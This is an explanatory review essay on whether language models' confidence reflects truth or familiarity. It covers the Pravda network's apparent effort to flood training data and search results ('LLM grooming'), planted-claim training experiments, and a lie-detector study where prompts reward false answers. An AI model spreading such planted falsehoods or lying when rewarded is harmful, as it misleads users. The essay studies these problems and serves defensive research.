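The pro-Russian Pravda network is the best-known attempt to flood the web with claims for models to absorb. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages, reports that a French government agency exposed more than 190 of the network's websites in February 2024. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), the network only republishes material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources.

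The sites seem to have few human readers. The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic say only that the network may be meant to influence chatbots.

In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false stories in about a third of their responses. NewsGuard chose stories that were already circulating, so this rate doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong about news in general. The audit tested finished products, including Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot, which can search the web before answering, so a chatbot could have learned a story in training or found it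 in a search.

The evidence for an effect through search is better. The Bulletin article reports that two organisations, one of them NewsGuard, found major chatbots citing the network's content in support of false claims. A chatbot that cites a recent page probably retrieved it while answering. NewsGuard, as quoted by Meduza, describes the network's target as chatbots' "retrieved data".

Repeating a claim online can affect a chatbot's answers through search results, even when the model has learned nothing false. Lawfare describes how disinformation exploits data voids, which are topics with little reliable coverage. If a campaign repeats a distinctive phrase across many sites, a search for that phrase may return mostly the campaign's pages, which the chatbot then summarises. Its answer may have a high token probability simply because the false story is in its context. If confidence is measured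 from token probability after the search, the answer could be wrongly counted as something the model knows. Reliable pages on the topic could correct the next answer, whereas an error learned in training lasts until developers change the model.

The effect on training is much less certain. If the 3.6 million articles averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would make up about 0.09% of a corpus the size of the OLMo-2 models', which has 4 trillion tokens. But the articles' share of the pages about each story matters more than their share of the corpus, and there might be almost no other pages about a false story involving an obscure official. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that a model could learn such a story thoroughly, but their experiment used 40,000 documents for one claim in a final round of training. A network's articles would be spread over many claims and mixed with far more text.

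State-linked text can make up a much larger share of the data in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. This figure covers openly state-controlled outlets, which also publish plenty of accurate news, so it does not measure planted falsehoods.

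A large share of such text in the training data also doesn't fully determine how a model answers. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested open models with prompts based on Russian disinformation and found that their responses also depended on the language and structure of the prompt. The prompt's language did not always shift responses toward the political leaning one might expect. The study suggests that when Lapa, a regional model built on Google's Gemma, answers in Russian, it may fall back on what Gemma had learned.

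Commentators disagree about how serious the threat is, and an article from the Australian university UTS (2025) discusses whether the concern is a moral panic. Some developers take precautions anyway. TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda network's sites and other sites under European Union sanctions from their training data, but a chatbot built on the model could still find those sites in a search.

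### Comparison with people

Repeating a claim in the prompt can raise a model's truth ratings about as much as repetition raises people's. After five exposures, ratings in one of Hassan and Barber's experiments were 0.73 points higher on a six-point scale, or about 15% of its range. Gemma's ratings rose by 0.98 points on a seven-point scale, or about 16%. However, people gave their ratings a week later, while Gemma still had the posts in its context. Bouleimen and colleagues compared only no exposure with five, so their results can't show whether each further repetition adds less, as it does in people.

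When people rate a statement's truth the first time they see it, repetition loses most of its effect. Griffin and colleagues found the same in GPT-3, with a truth offset of 0.00, but the interval was wide (−0.36 to 0.44). GPT-3 could also have copied its earlier truth rating, since the second prompt included it.

Knowing the truth does little to protect people from the effect of repetition, and training also overrode facts as familiar as the zebra's name in the models that Churina and colleagues tested. But the outcomes differ in kind, because a person who rereads a false statement usually becomes slightly less sure that it is false, while these models often gave the false answer. The training text also effectively contradicted the correct answer by putting another in its place many times, whereas a few repetitions of a bare claim are enough to affect people.

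The closest parallel between models and people may be forgetting where a claim came from. People who forget the source rely more on familiarity. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, when a model that had not been trained on documents asserting a false claim went along with that claim in its prompt, its answer almost always cited the prompt as the source. Models trained on such documents presented the claim as their own knowledge and invented supporting details.

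It is unclear whether anything in a model works like the feeling of ease in people. Griffin and colleagues suggest that a model's internal activity might indicate that a statement has appeared before, and that the model might have learned to connect this signal with the word "true". The model might instead be imitating human text, in which people often accept claims they have heard many times. Neither Griffin and colleagues' experiment nor Bouleimen and colleagues' can distinguish between these explanations. A better test would make new statements more or less probable to a model without changing their meaning, and check whether its truth ratings changed. Reber and Schwarz did something similar with people by varying the colour of text.

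Training on a false claim can work without anything like felt ease, because it directly raises the probability of the false answer.

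## What does model confidence track besides fluency?

Training on text raises the probability of whatever the text repeats, true or false. A model's confidence may still contain some information about truth that repetition doesn't explain. Researchers could test this by comparing equally familiar answers and checking whether the model is more confident in the right ones. The closest experiments hold other things fixed, such as the strength of the evidence, so they show that confidence carries information about whether an answer is right, but not how much of it comes from familiarity.

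A model's confidence can have a respectable AUROC even if it reflects only which subjects are well known. Suppose a model gives 100 answers about famous subjects at 95% confidence and gets 90 right, then gives 100 answers about obscure subjects at 60% confidence and gets 40 right. Its confidence has an AUROC of 0.77 across all 200 answers, but 0.5 within each group, which is no better than chance, because every answer in a group has the same confidence.

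With *Z* = 1 for a right answer and *C* for confidence, a regression can make the comparison directly:

$$\log \frac{P(Z=1)}{P(Z=0)} = \alpha_f + \beta C$$

Here *α_f* is a separate baseline for each level of familiarity *f*. If *β* is above zero, confidence helps separate right answers from equally familiar wrong ones. In their study of films and songs, Ni and colleagues instead held confidence roughly fixed and compared popularity.

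### An ideal observer's confidence

The best case that confidence tracks evidence comes from Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. They borrowed a framework from neuroscience called statistical decision confidence. An observer must choose between answers A and B. The evidence for A has strength Δ, which is negative when it favours B, but the observer has access only to a noisy version of it:

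$$d = \Delta + \epsilon$$

The observer chooses A if *d* is positive and B if it is negative. The further *d* is from zero, the more likely the choice is to be right, so an ideal observer's confidence rises with the size of *d*.

Nobody can observe *d* inside a language model, so the researchers used the difference between the logits of the two answers. Logits are the scores that a model converts into token probabilities. A difference of 2 in favour of A means that the model finds A about 7.4 times as probable as B. If this difference behaves like *d*, it should show four signatures:

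- The model chooses A more often as the evidence for A gets stronger.
- The logit difference shifts steadily towards A as the evidence for A gets stronger.
- When the evidence is equally strong, answers with a larger logit difference are more often right.
- As the evidence gets stronger, confidence rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones.

The fall in confidence on wrong answers is the strictest test, and it may seem odd at first. It follows from the noise. For an observer whose noise has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts:

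| Strength of the evidence | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| Average size of *d* when right | 0.80 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Average size of *d* when wrong | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

When the evidence strongly favours A, the observer chooses B only if the noise pushes *d* past zero, and the noise rarely pushes it far past. The observer should therefore have low confidence in its wrong answers to easy questions. If confidence depended only on how easy a question looked, it would instead be higher on easy questions, even when the answer was wrong.

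In the first tests, models saw simple images and had to say which of two patches had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was angular or round. A model produces the same logits every time it sees the same image, so the researchers created the equivalent of noise by varying irrelevant details, such as the circles' exact positions. On the contrast task, Qwen2.5-VL 7B's confidence rose with the strength of the evidence when its answer was right (slope +8.08) and fell when it was wrong (slope −1.11). Two Gemma models and a reasoning model, Gemini Flash 3, showed the same pattern, except that Gemma 3 12B's confidence in wrong answers about contrast stayed flat.

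### Comparing cities from memory

The researchers also ran a test closer to a factual dispute. They asked models which of two cities had the larger population, using 50,000 pairs of cities that the researchers list as having more than a million people. They measured the strength of the evidence as the logarithm of the ratio between the two populations.

Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time, but all four signatures appeared. Its confidence rose with the population ratio on right answers (a slope of +0.304) and fell on wrong ones (−0.145). The contrast was sharper in Gemma 3 12B, with slopes of +0.678 and −0.589. Among pairs with similar population ratios, both models were right more often when the logit difference was larger. Although confidence followed the ideal pattern on average, it was a poor guide to individual answers, with an AUROC of 0.59 in each model.

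The test holds the population ratio fixed but not how familiar the cities are. A model that always chose the city that appears in more text would probably show all four signatures too. Large cities tend to appear in more text than small ones, so the difference in familiarity would behave like the difference in population plus noise, as the framework assumes. Such a model might call Milan larger than Surat, an Indian city with several times as many people, because English texts mention Milan more. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare pairs of cities that appear about equally often in the training text.

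Kumaran and colleagues discuss a similar problem in a thought experiment. Someone asks a model which of two items it has met more often during an experiment, but the model can't separate this from how familiar the items already were. Its evidence then contains both kinds of familiarity:

$$d = \Delta_{\text{experiment}} + \Delta_{\text{world}} + \epsilon$$

The model could compute its confidence perfectly from *d* and still be confidently wrong about the experiment if *d* is poor evidence.

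The logit difference could represent the probability of being right, or only the strength of the evidence, regardless of how reliable that evidence is. Both would produce the four signatures. But if it represents only strength, the same logit difference will mean lower accuracy where the evidence is less reliable. A model might then be equally confident about two pairs of cities when its information about one pair is much worse. The experiments did not vary reliability separately, so they can't show which interpretation is right.

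The full pattern did not appear in complex visual reasoning. The researchers showed Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 computer-generated scenes of coloured objects and asked whether two groups contained equal numbers, or whether a certain object was present. They blurred the images to make the questions harder. Logit differences still helped predict correctness after accounting for blur, raising the AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072. But as images got clearer, confidence in wrong answers stayed about flat in three of the four tests and rose slightly in the other. The researchers do not count this as a failure, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the framework no longer predicts how confidence in wrong answers should change. That is reasonable, but it limits the positive result to tasks where someone can say exactly what the evidence is, which is not possible in most factual disputes.

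### Judging whether an answer is right

Another approach is to ask the model to evaluate an answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the 2022 study that introduced P(True), is an early source for the view that models can do this. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, cites it as evidence that both token-based and verbalised confidence carry some information about correctness.

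Cacioli asked 33 models to answer up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions each and to state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.498, or chance, in the tiny Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 in Claude Opus 4.6. On average, it was higher for applied and professional subjects (0.750) than for natural science (0.662) or formal reasoning (0.655), although the models answered the applied questions least accurately.

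A model's AUROC can rise without the model getting better at recognising its errors. Cacioli took questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence and checked how its successor answered them. Gemma 4 31B corrected 82.6% of Gemma 3 27B's confident errors, but remained about as confident in the ones it repeated. Its improvement came mostly from answering more questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident errors, but its confidence in the rest was 7.9 points lower on average.

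Even so, a model could score well here just by giving higher confidence on subjects that appeared often in its training data. When Kim and Kang compared answers to the same question, stated confidence barely helped identify the correct ones.

### Looking for truth inside the model

Probes, which read a model's internal activations, can sometimes identify the truth when the model's output is wrong. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that was asked "Is Sting a police officer?" The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" only 0.20, perhaps because Sting sang in a band called the Police, but a probe correctly favoured "no". Familiar words seem to have skewed the model's output but not the probe's result.

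The researchers tested two old models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. On one set of true and false claims, GPT-J's probabilities identified the right verdict 50.4% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the probe. On the other two sets, the probe's advantage was 4.5 and 0.7 percentage points. Confident disagreements between probe and output were rare on those two sets. More often, the model was confidently wrong and the probe was unsure. The probe had learned from many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT-2 XL on right answers, its outputs beat the probe on two of the three sets. Part of the probe's advantage may therefore come from its training rather than from hidden knowledge of the truth.

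Later work reports similar cases and similar doubts. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a study by Hadas Orgad and colleagues in which a model could encode the right answer while writing a wrong one, but truth probes generalised poorly to new sets of questions. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) warns that many earlier probes may have learned accidental features of their data, because researchers trained and tested them on similar questions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

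Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes respond to likelihood. They gave a model a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, along with several examples of questions answered falsely. The model then found a false answer to the next question more probable than the true one. A probe that measured only likelihood would rank the answers backwards and have an AUROC close to 0. These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

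| What the probe learned from | AUROC when false answers are more likely |
|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.982 |
| Role-play in which characters are honest or deceptive | 0.720 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.639 |
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 |

The probe trained on plain statements detected something other than how likely a statement was in the current conversation. But the prompt did not change how often each claim had appeared in the model's training data. One of the probe's two training sets consisted of statements about which country a city is in. In ordinary text, "Paris" appears with "France" far more often than with "Peru". A probe that had learned which names often appear together would still favour the true answer in this test, however likely the prompt made a false one.

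The researchers also defined truth by the model's usual answers and excluded questions that it normally got wrong. This makes sense for detecting lies, since they wanted to test whether a probe can recover the model's knowledge. But it leaves out popular myths that the model normally repeats, where familiarity and truth conflict.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor von Klinski and colleagues matched true and false statements by frequency. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer by using token probability to measure familiarity alongside a truth probe. True and false statements generally had the highest probabilities, fictional ones came next, and synthetic ones had the lowest, so a high probability did not mark a statement as true. But group averages don't show whether each true statement was more familiar than a comparable false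 one. A stricter test would be to train a probe on ordinary facts and apply it to pairs in which the false statement is more common in the language model's training text than the true one.

### Confidence that models share

The strongest evidence against self-knowledge comes from comparing models with each other. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. The models replied yes or no, usually before attempting the question. If a model has self-knowledge, its yeses should match its own strengths better than they match another model's.

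Simple agreement between yes-or-no replies can be misleading. Suppose one model says yes to 80% of questions and another to 30%, and the second says yes only to questions the first also says yes to. They disagree on half the questions, but may rank them in the same order of difficulty. Moran and Whiting therefore used a statistical method that assumes a model says yes when a hidden score exceeds its own threshold, and estimated how similar the models' hidden scores were.

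On the general-knowledge questions, a single shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in these scores. On factual tasks, the models mostly agreed on which questions were hard but differed in how readily they said yes. This shared estimate of difficulty was only a moderate guide to accuracy. Across all the general-knowledge questions, it correlated at 0.591 with how hard the questions actually were for the models, but this fell to 0.230 after the researchers removed questions on which nearly all the models agreed or nearly all gave the same result.

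They then compared pairs of models to test whether, when one said it could answer a question and the other said it could not, the first was more likely to be right. The average relation for general knowledge was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Even this small relation disappeared among models with similar overall accuracy. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because some reasoning models solved the problem while deciding whether they could.

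A model's own confidence sometimes predicted its correctness less well than the average confidence of a group of models. Claude 3 Haiku judged 20 times whether it could answer each general-knowledge question, and its share of yes answers predicted its correctness with an AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.750 for the average judgement of all the models. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.731 and 0.751. The group has an advantage because averaging over many models removes noise, but a model with much private knowledge of its abilities should overcome that advantage.

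The shared factor may be familiarity, since the models learned from similar text, in which the same topics would be common. This is a conjecture, because Moran and Whiting did not measure how often anything appeared in that text. They suggest that models respond to surface cues such as a question's length, vocabulary and apparent complexity. Counting the relevant documents for each question, as Kandpal and colleagues did for accuracy, would help to distinguish these explanations.

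The study also measures only one kind of confidence, a yes or no given before the model has an answer to evaluate, which can't express small differences. The results therefore don't rule out that a model could judge a specific answer well once it has written one. They do suggest that confidence about a question is of little use in a dispute over who invented the telephone, because the question is equally hard whether the answer is Bell or Meucci.

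### How a model computes the confidence it states

Stated confidence could simply be token probability put into words. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, using trivia questions and mainly Gemma 3 27B. They also examined whether the model computes its confidence when it has to give a rating, or forms an assessment as soon as it has processed the answer and retrieves that assessment later.

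The results suggest that the model computes its confidence before it processes the request for a rating. The key position is the line break immediately after the answer, which comes before that request. When the researchers shifted the activations there in the direction typical of high confidence, the stated confidence rose, and shifting them the other way lowered it. When they copied the activations at this position from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, the second question's rating fell, although the question and its answer stayed the same.

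The researchers then blocked connections between parts of the text to trace where the information went next. Blocking the final position's direct access to the question and answer had no more effect than blocking an irrelevant position. With a short prompt, blocking the final position's access to the line break changed up to about 21% of ratings. Changes at the position that produces the first word of the answer had no effect on the rating, which would be surprising if the rating only reflected how probable that word had been.

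Six measures based on token probability accounted for 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break accounted for 38%. The researchers interpret these activations as reflecting a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

But confidence that differs from token probability isn't necessarily more accurate. In this experiment, the average log-probability of the answer predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 versus 0.71. The additional information in stated confidence could concern whether the answer is true, but it could also reflect how familiar the topic is or how people usually talk about certainty. *Not One Belief* cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction in a model's activations that best predicts accuracy is almost unrelated to the one behind its stated confidence.

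Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what stated confidence adds to token probability. In four models answering without written reasoning, he removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. The remainder predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49), but it did help predict whether the model would later keep its answer. When he instead removed from token probability what it shared with stated confidence, the remainder still predicted correctness, with a median AUROC of 0.69.

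*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. Models checked their answers and then tried to correct them. Stated confidence was a far better predictor than token probability of whether a model would detect an error. This could be another case of stated confidence predicting what the model will do next. However, the model's activations just after the answer also predicted which errors it could correct, while neither stated confidence nor token probability did. So the model's internal state seems to contain some information about whether it can produce a better answer, even if its stated confidence doesn't reflect that information.

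The advantage of token probability is less clear in reasoning models. Kumaran could compare token probability with stated confidence in seven combinations of model and benchmark, and stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in four. He points out that the probability of the final answer captures only a small part of a reasoning model's uncertainty, because much of that uncertainty arises in the steps leading to the answer.

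## When is frequency a good guide to truth?

A model's confidence can be a useful guide even if it mostly reflects familiarity, as long as familiar answers are usually right. Frequency is a good guide to truth when the people who repeat a claim reached it independently and are more often right than wrong, but a poor one when they copied each other or share a misconception.

### Ecological validity

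A cue's ecological validity is how often it favours the right answer when it favours one answer over another. If it favours the right answer *R* times and the wrong one *W* times, its validity is *R*/(*R* + *W*). The idea comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik.

Suppose someone answers 100 two-option questions by choosing the answer that appears more often in text. In 20 questions the two answers are equally common, so the person has to guess and gets 10 right on average. In the other 80, the more common answer is right 60 times, which gives frequency a validity of 0.75. The person can therefore expect to get 70 right overall.

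The average can hide large differences between topics. If 70 of the 80 questions are about geography and the more frequent answer is correct for 58 of them, the validity of frequency on that topic is 0.83. If the other 10 are about popular myths and the more frequent answer is correct for only 2, the validity is 0.20, and choosing the rarer answer would work better. A developer who measured 0.75 overall would have the wrong figure if users mostly disputed the model's answers about myths.

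### Recognition as a cue

The best-studied cue of this kind is whether a person has heard of something. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, proposed the recognition heuristic, in which a person who recognises only one of two objects infers that it has the higher value on whatever they are judging. They asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. About half of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio.

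Knowing less can help when recognition is a better cue than what people know about the things they recognise. Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagine a girl who recognises 50 of the 100 largest German cities. The recognised city is larger in 80% of the pairs where she knows only one name, and she is right in 60% of the pairs where she knows both. Pairs with one recognised city make up about 50.5% of all pairs, and the other two kinds about 24.7% each, so her expected score is

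$$0.505 \times 0.8 + 0.247 \times 0.6 + 0.247 \times 0.5 \approx 0.68$$

Her older sister, who has heard of all 100 cities, can never use recognition and scores 60%.

Recognition works here because newspapers write more about large cities. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles that mentioned each German city with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The number of articles correlated 0.70 with population and 0.79 with the share of Chicago residents who recognised the city. Recognition correlated 0.60 with population. Essen and Dortmund, which are large but got little coverage, were less well known than their size would suggest. A language model also learns about cities from text, so it should be prone to the same errors.

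The same cue can be valid for one question and useless for another. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, report that recognising a Swiss city had a validity of 0.86 for judging its population but 0.51 for judging its distance from the centre of Switzerland. People's choices agreed with the heuristic 89% of the time for population and 54% for distance, which suggests that they can tell when recognition is relevant. But Pohl (2011), in *On the use of recognition in inferential decision making*, reports that in a distance task where recognition was worthless, some participants nearly always chose the city they recognised and others nearly always chose the one they did not. An average near 50% therefore doesn't show that people ignored the cue.

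Critics mainly dispute the claim that people use recognition alone. Pohl notes that a person who recognises a city often also knows why, for example because it is a state capital or has a car factory. Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that this knowledge guides the inference. In an experiment by Daniel Oppenheimer, students compared real places such as Chernobyl with invented ones such as "Heingjing", and judged the real place larger less than half the time. Presumably they knew that Chernobyl is famous for its nuclear accident. Gigerenzer and Goldstein reply that the heuristic requires pairs drawn fairly from a real set of objects, which cannot include invented cities.

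On the other side, Goldstein and Gigerenzer taught American students that German cities with major-league football teams tend to be large. The students still chose a recognised city without a team as the larger over an unrecognised one in 273 of 296 cases. Both sides agree that recognition is a bad cue when a name is famous for reasons unrelated to the question.

Repetition can also make the cue less valid. Goldstein and Gigerenzer showed 16 people in Munich the names of American cities in weekly sessions. By the fourth week, participants more often chose cities they knew only from the experiment over cities they had heard of before. Their accuracy on repeated questions fell from 74.8% to 71.3%, although with so few people, chance could explain part of the drop.

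### Whether fluency deserves trust

The recognition heuristic concerns names, but a similar argument applies to whole statements. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, defend people's tendency to believe what is easy to process. They adopt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, and they count a process as reliable if it does better than chance. For statements that a person has met before, Bayes' rule gives

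$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{fluent}) = \frac{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true})}{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true}) + P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{false})\,P(\text{false})}$$

Reber and Unkelbach assume that encountering a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false. The formula then reduces to *P*(true), the share of true statements among those a person has encountered. If that share is 90%, someone who believed every fluent statement would be right 90% of the time. People are more cautious than this, and participants in an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl judged about 59% of repeated statements true. Rounded to 60%, that rate would give an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%, which is still better than chance.

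This is a reason to trust what one has heard, but it doesn't help much when someone has heard both answers in a dispute. If truth makes no difference to fluency, the more fluent answer is no more likely to be true. The defence also has to show that people repeat true statements more often than false ones. Reber and Unkelbach expect this partly because a fact like the height of the Great Pyramid has one true value and many false ones, so no single false value should be as common as the true one unless a particular error spreads. Speakers also usually try to say what they believe. As evidence that most statements are true, Reber and Unkelbach cite a study of cancer information that found inaccuracies in fewer than 2% of cases, both on Wikipedia and in an expert-reviewed database. They acknowledge that there is little research on how often everyday statements are true, and they make exceptions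 for advertising and political campaigns.

There is also some evidence that ease of reading reflects belief more than truth. In one set of experiments, participants found true statements easier to read than false ones only when they already knew whether the statements were true.

If people treat ease as a sign of truth because the two usually go together, they should be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach tested this in three experiments in *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007). The first varied fluency directly and reproduced the usual effect, in which people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to process. The second reversed the effect by first showing participants clearly false statements that were easy to read, such as "Aluminum is heavier than gold", and clearly true ones that were hard to read, such as "A day has 24 h". In the third, participants learned from colour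 contrast that ease meant falsehood, then applied this to statements that were easy because they had been repeated. Later experiments that varied contrast and repetition independently did not find this transfer, so people may learn about each source of ease separately.

*Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can make information seem more fake as well as more true. This would be hard to explain if ease of processing simply made people more favourable towards a claim, and it supports the view that the meaning of familiarity depends on the setting.

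### Confidence and majority opinion

People are usually more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, but this may be because most people usually get the answer right. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, separated general-knowledge questions that most participants answered correctly from those that most answered wrongly. Confidence correlated positively with accuracy on the first group and negatively on the second, where people who gave the wrong answer were more confident than those who gave the right one. Koriat (2011) found the same pattern in perceptual judgements, and Koriat and Adiv (2015), in *The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence*, review similar evidence from other areas.

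According to Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, a person facing a two-option question draws several considerations from memory, chooses the answer that most of them support, and is more confident the more they agree. People draw from much the same stock of considerations. Suppose 70% of this stock supports answer A, and each person draws three considerations at random. About 78% of people will choose A, and on average 81% of the considerations they drew will support their choice. For the 22% who choose B, the average will be 71%. The majority will therefore be more confident on average, whether A is true or false.

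Conformity can strengthen this effect but isn't necessary for it. Koriat, Adiv-Mashinsky and colleagues (2018) found that people expressed majority views more confidently and fluently even when they had no information about what others thought. Telling them the majority view increased the difference. A weaker version of the effect remained among participants who were misled into thinking the majority view was the minority one.

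In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Koriat (2015) simulated pairs of people in which the more confident member's answer always won. The pairs did better than their better member on questions where the majority was right, but worse where it was wrong. This is similar to the probability-based rule, which also uses confidence to settle disagreements. Asking a model the same question many times resembles Koriat's repeated draws from memory and has the same weakness.

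### Seven sources against three

A majority can still be good evidence. Suppose that ten sources answer a question with two possible answers, which are equally likely beforehand. Each source is right with probability 0.6, whichever answer is true, and they reach their answers independently. If seven say A and three say B, each source for A multiplies the odds of A by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each source for B divides them by 1.5:

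$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = 1.5^{7-3} \approx 5.06$$

A therefore has a probability of 5.06/6.06, or about 84%. But if the seven sources all copied one original without checking it, they count as one source against three. The odds of A then fall to 1.5⁻², or about 0.44, which is a probability of about 31%, so the minority answer is more likely to be right.

The result depends on how many independent originals there are behind the seven:

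| Independent sources for A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that A is right | 31% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 69% | 84% |

Whether frequency is a good guide also depends on the sources being better than chance. If each were right only 40% of the time, as might happen with a popular myth, an answer supported by seven independent sources and opposed by three would have a 16% chance of being true.

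Agreement can be much stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. If independent sources choose the right answer 60% of the time and each of four wrong answers 10% of the time, each source multiplies the odds of the answer it gives over any other answer by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Writers who independently get the height of a pyramid wrong will rarely give the same figure, so a shared wrong figure is more likely to come from copying than from coincidence.

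### Whether followers add weight

Philosophers have debated whether the number of people who hold a view matters when some of them took it from others. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Once we know what the guru believes, the followers' agreement tells us nothing more. In terms of probability, what matters is the ratio

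$$\frac{P(\text{follower agrees} \mid \text{guru says } A,\ A \text{ true})}{P(\text{follower agrees} \mid \text{guru says } A,\ A \text{ false})}$$

A follower who can't tell the guru's true claims from the false ones is equally likely to agree with either. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so such followers add no weight to the guru's claim, however many there are. On Goldman's account, a follower who is not completely independent still adds weight if they would reject some of the guru's errors, because their ratio is then above 1.

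David Coady replies in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that people also choose whom to follow. If they are reasonably good at recognising experts, having many followers is evidence of expertise, even if the followers can't assess any particular claim. Jennifer Lackey, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), objects to treating dependence itself as the problem. People who rely on someone else's word normally watch for signs that the source is unreliable, and can take responsibility for what they believe. If someone would accept anything, their agreement is worthless because they are a poor judge.

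Both replies fit Goldman's ratio if followers' agreement depends in some way on the truth. If each follower accepts 90% of an original source's true claims and 60% of its false ones, the ratio is 1.5, the same as for an independent source that is right 60% of the time. If the six copiers in the earlier example accepted claims at these rates and checked the claim separately, answer A would again be 84% likely. But followers often trust someone for the same reason, such as the person's fame. If that reason is bad, it misleads all of them, and adding more followers doesn't help.

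### Copies in training text

Pretraining does not distinguish between these cases. If seven documents say A and three say B in the same context, the ideal predictor gives A a probability of 0.7, whether the evidence makes A 84% likely or 31% likely. The model could tell these cases apart only if the documents contained signs of copying that helped it predict their text.

Deduplication, which removes identical or nearly identical documents before training, corrects part of the problem. If the seven documents are word-for-word copies, it leaves one document for A and three for B. The ideal predictor then gives A a probability of 25%, close to the 31% that the evidence supports. Independent writers rarely produce the same long passage, so deduplication mostly removes real copies. But it misses reworded copies, such as a hundred newspapers' rewrites of one news agency story. Slocum and colleagues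 found that a planted claim generalised better when it appeared in many kinds of document, so reworded copies may influence a model more than identical ones.

Counting copies can also mislead because readers who check a claim and find it doubtful usually write nothing, so their doubts are missing from the text. A claim may therefore have many copies only because many people saw it.

Developers can also give more weight to curated sources such as encyclopaedias and textbooks. If a source that is right 90% of the time makes a claim, the odds that the claim is true are multiplied by 9. Five independent sources that are each right 60% of the time multiply the odds by about 7.6, and six multiply them by about 11.4, so it takes six of them to outweigh the one better source. Curation makes frequency a better guide to truth as long as the chosen sources do not all repeat the same mistake. Textbooks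 are vulnerable to this because their writers often consult earlier textbooks.

Machine-written text adds copies that are hard to detect. A model that has learned a myth can write a thousand pages that repeat it, each in different words. Deduplication would keep most of these pages, even though they come from the same training data. If the model looked up reliable sources before writing, its pages could add some evidence, as Lackey's more careful followers do. Models from different developers often share errors, so they are not fully independent either.

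Machine-written text also makes good prose a less valid cue for readers. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, argue that polished writing used to be an imperfect sign of competence because it took education and editing to produce. When given no other signal, their 81 participants rated fluent fabrications at 6.28 on average and accurate texts at 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant.

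### Where frequency is strong and where it is weak

Frequency should be most reliable for stable facts that many people have reason to check, such as the capital of France or the director of a well-known film. Writers can look these up independently, and readers notice mistakes. Consistent with this, Ni and colleagues found that co-occurrence on Wikipedia was a much better guide to film directors than to basketball players' birthplaces.

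Frequency should be a worse guide to truth for findings that have changed, because the old text remains after the correction. The outdated medical advice that Vladika and colleagues found in models is an example. Many independent experts may have had good reasons to support the old advice, but they wrote before the new evidence appeared, so counting how many agreed doesn't show what the current evidence supports.

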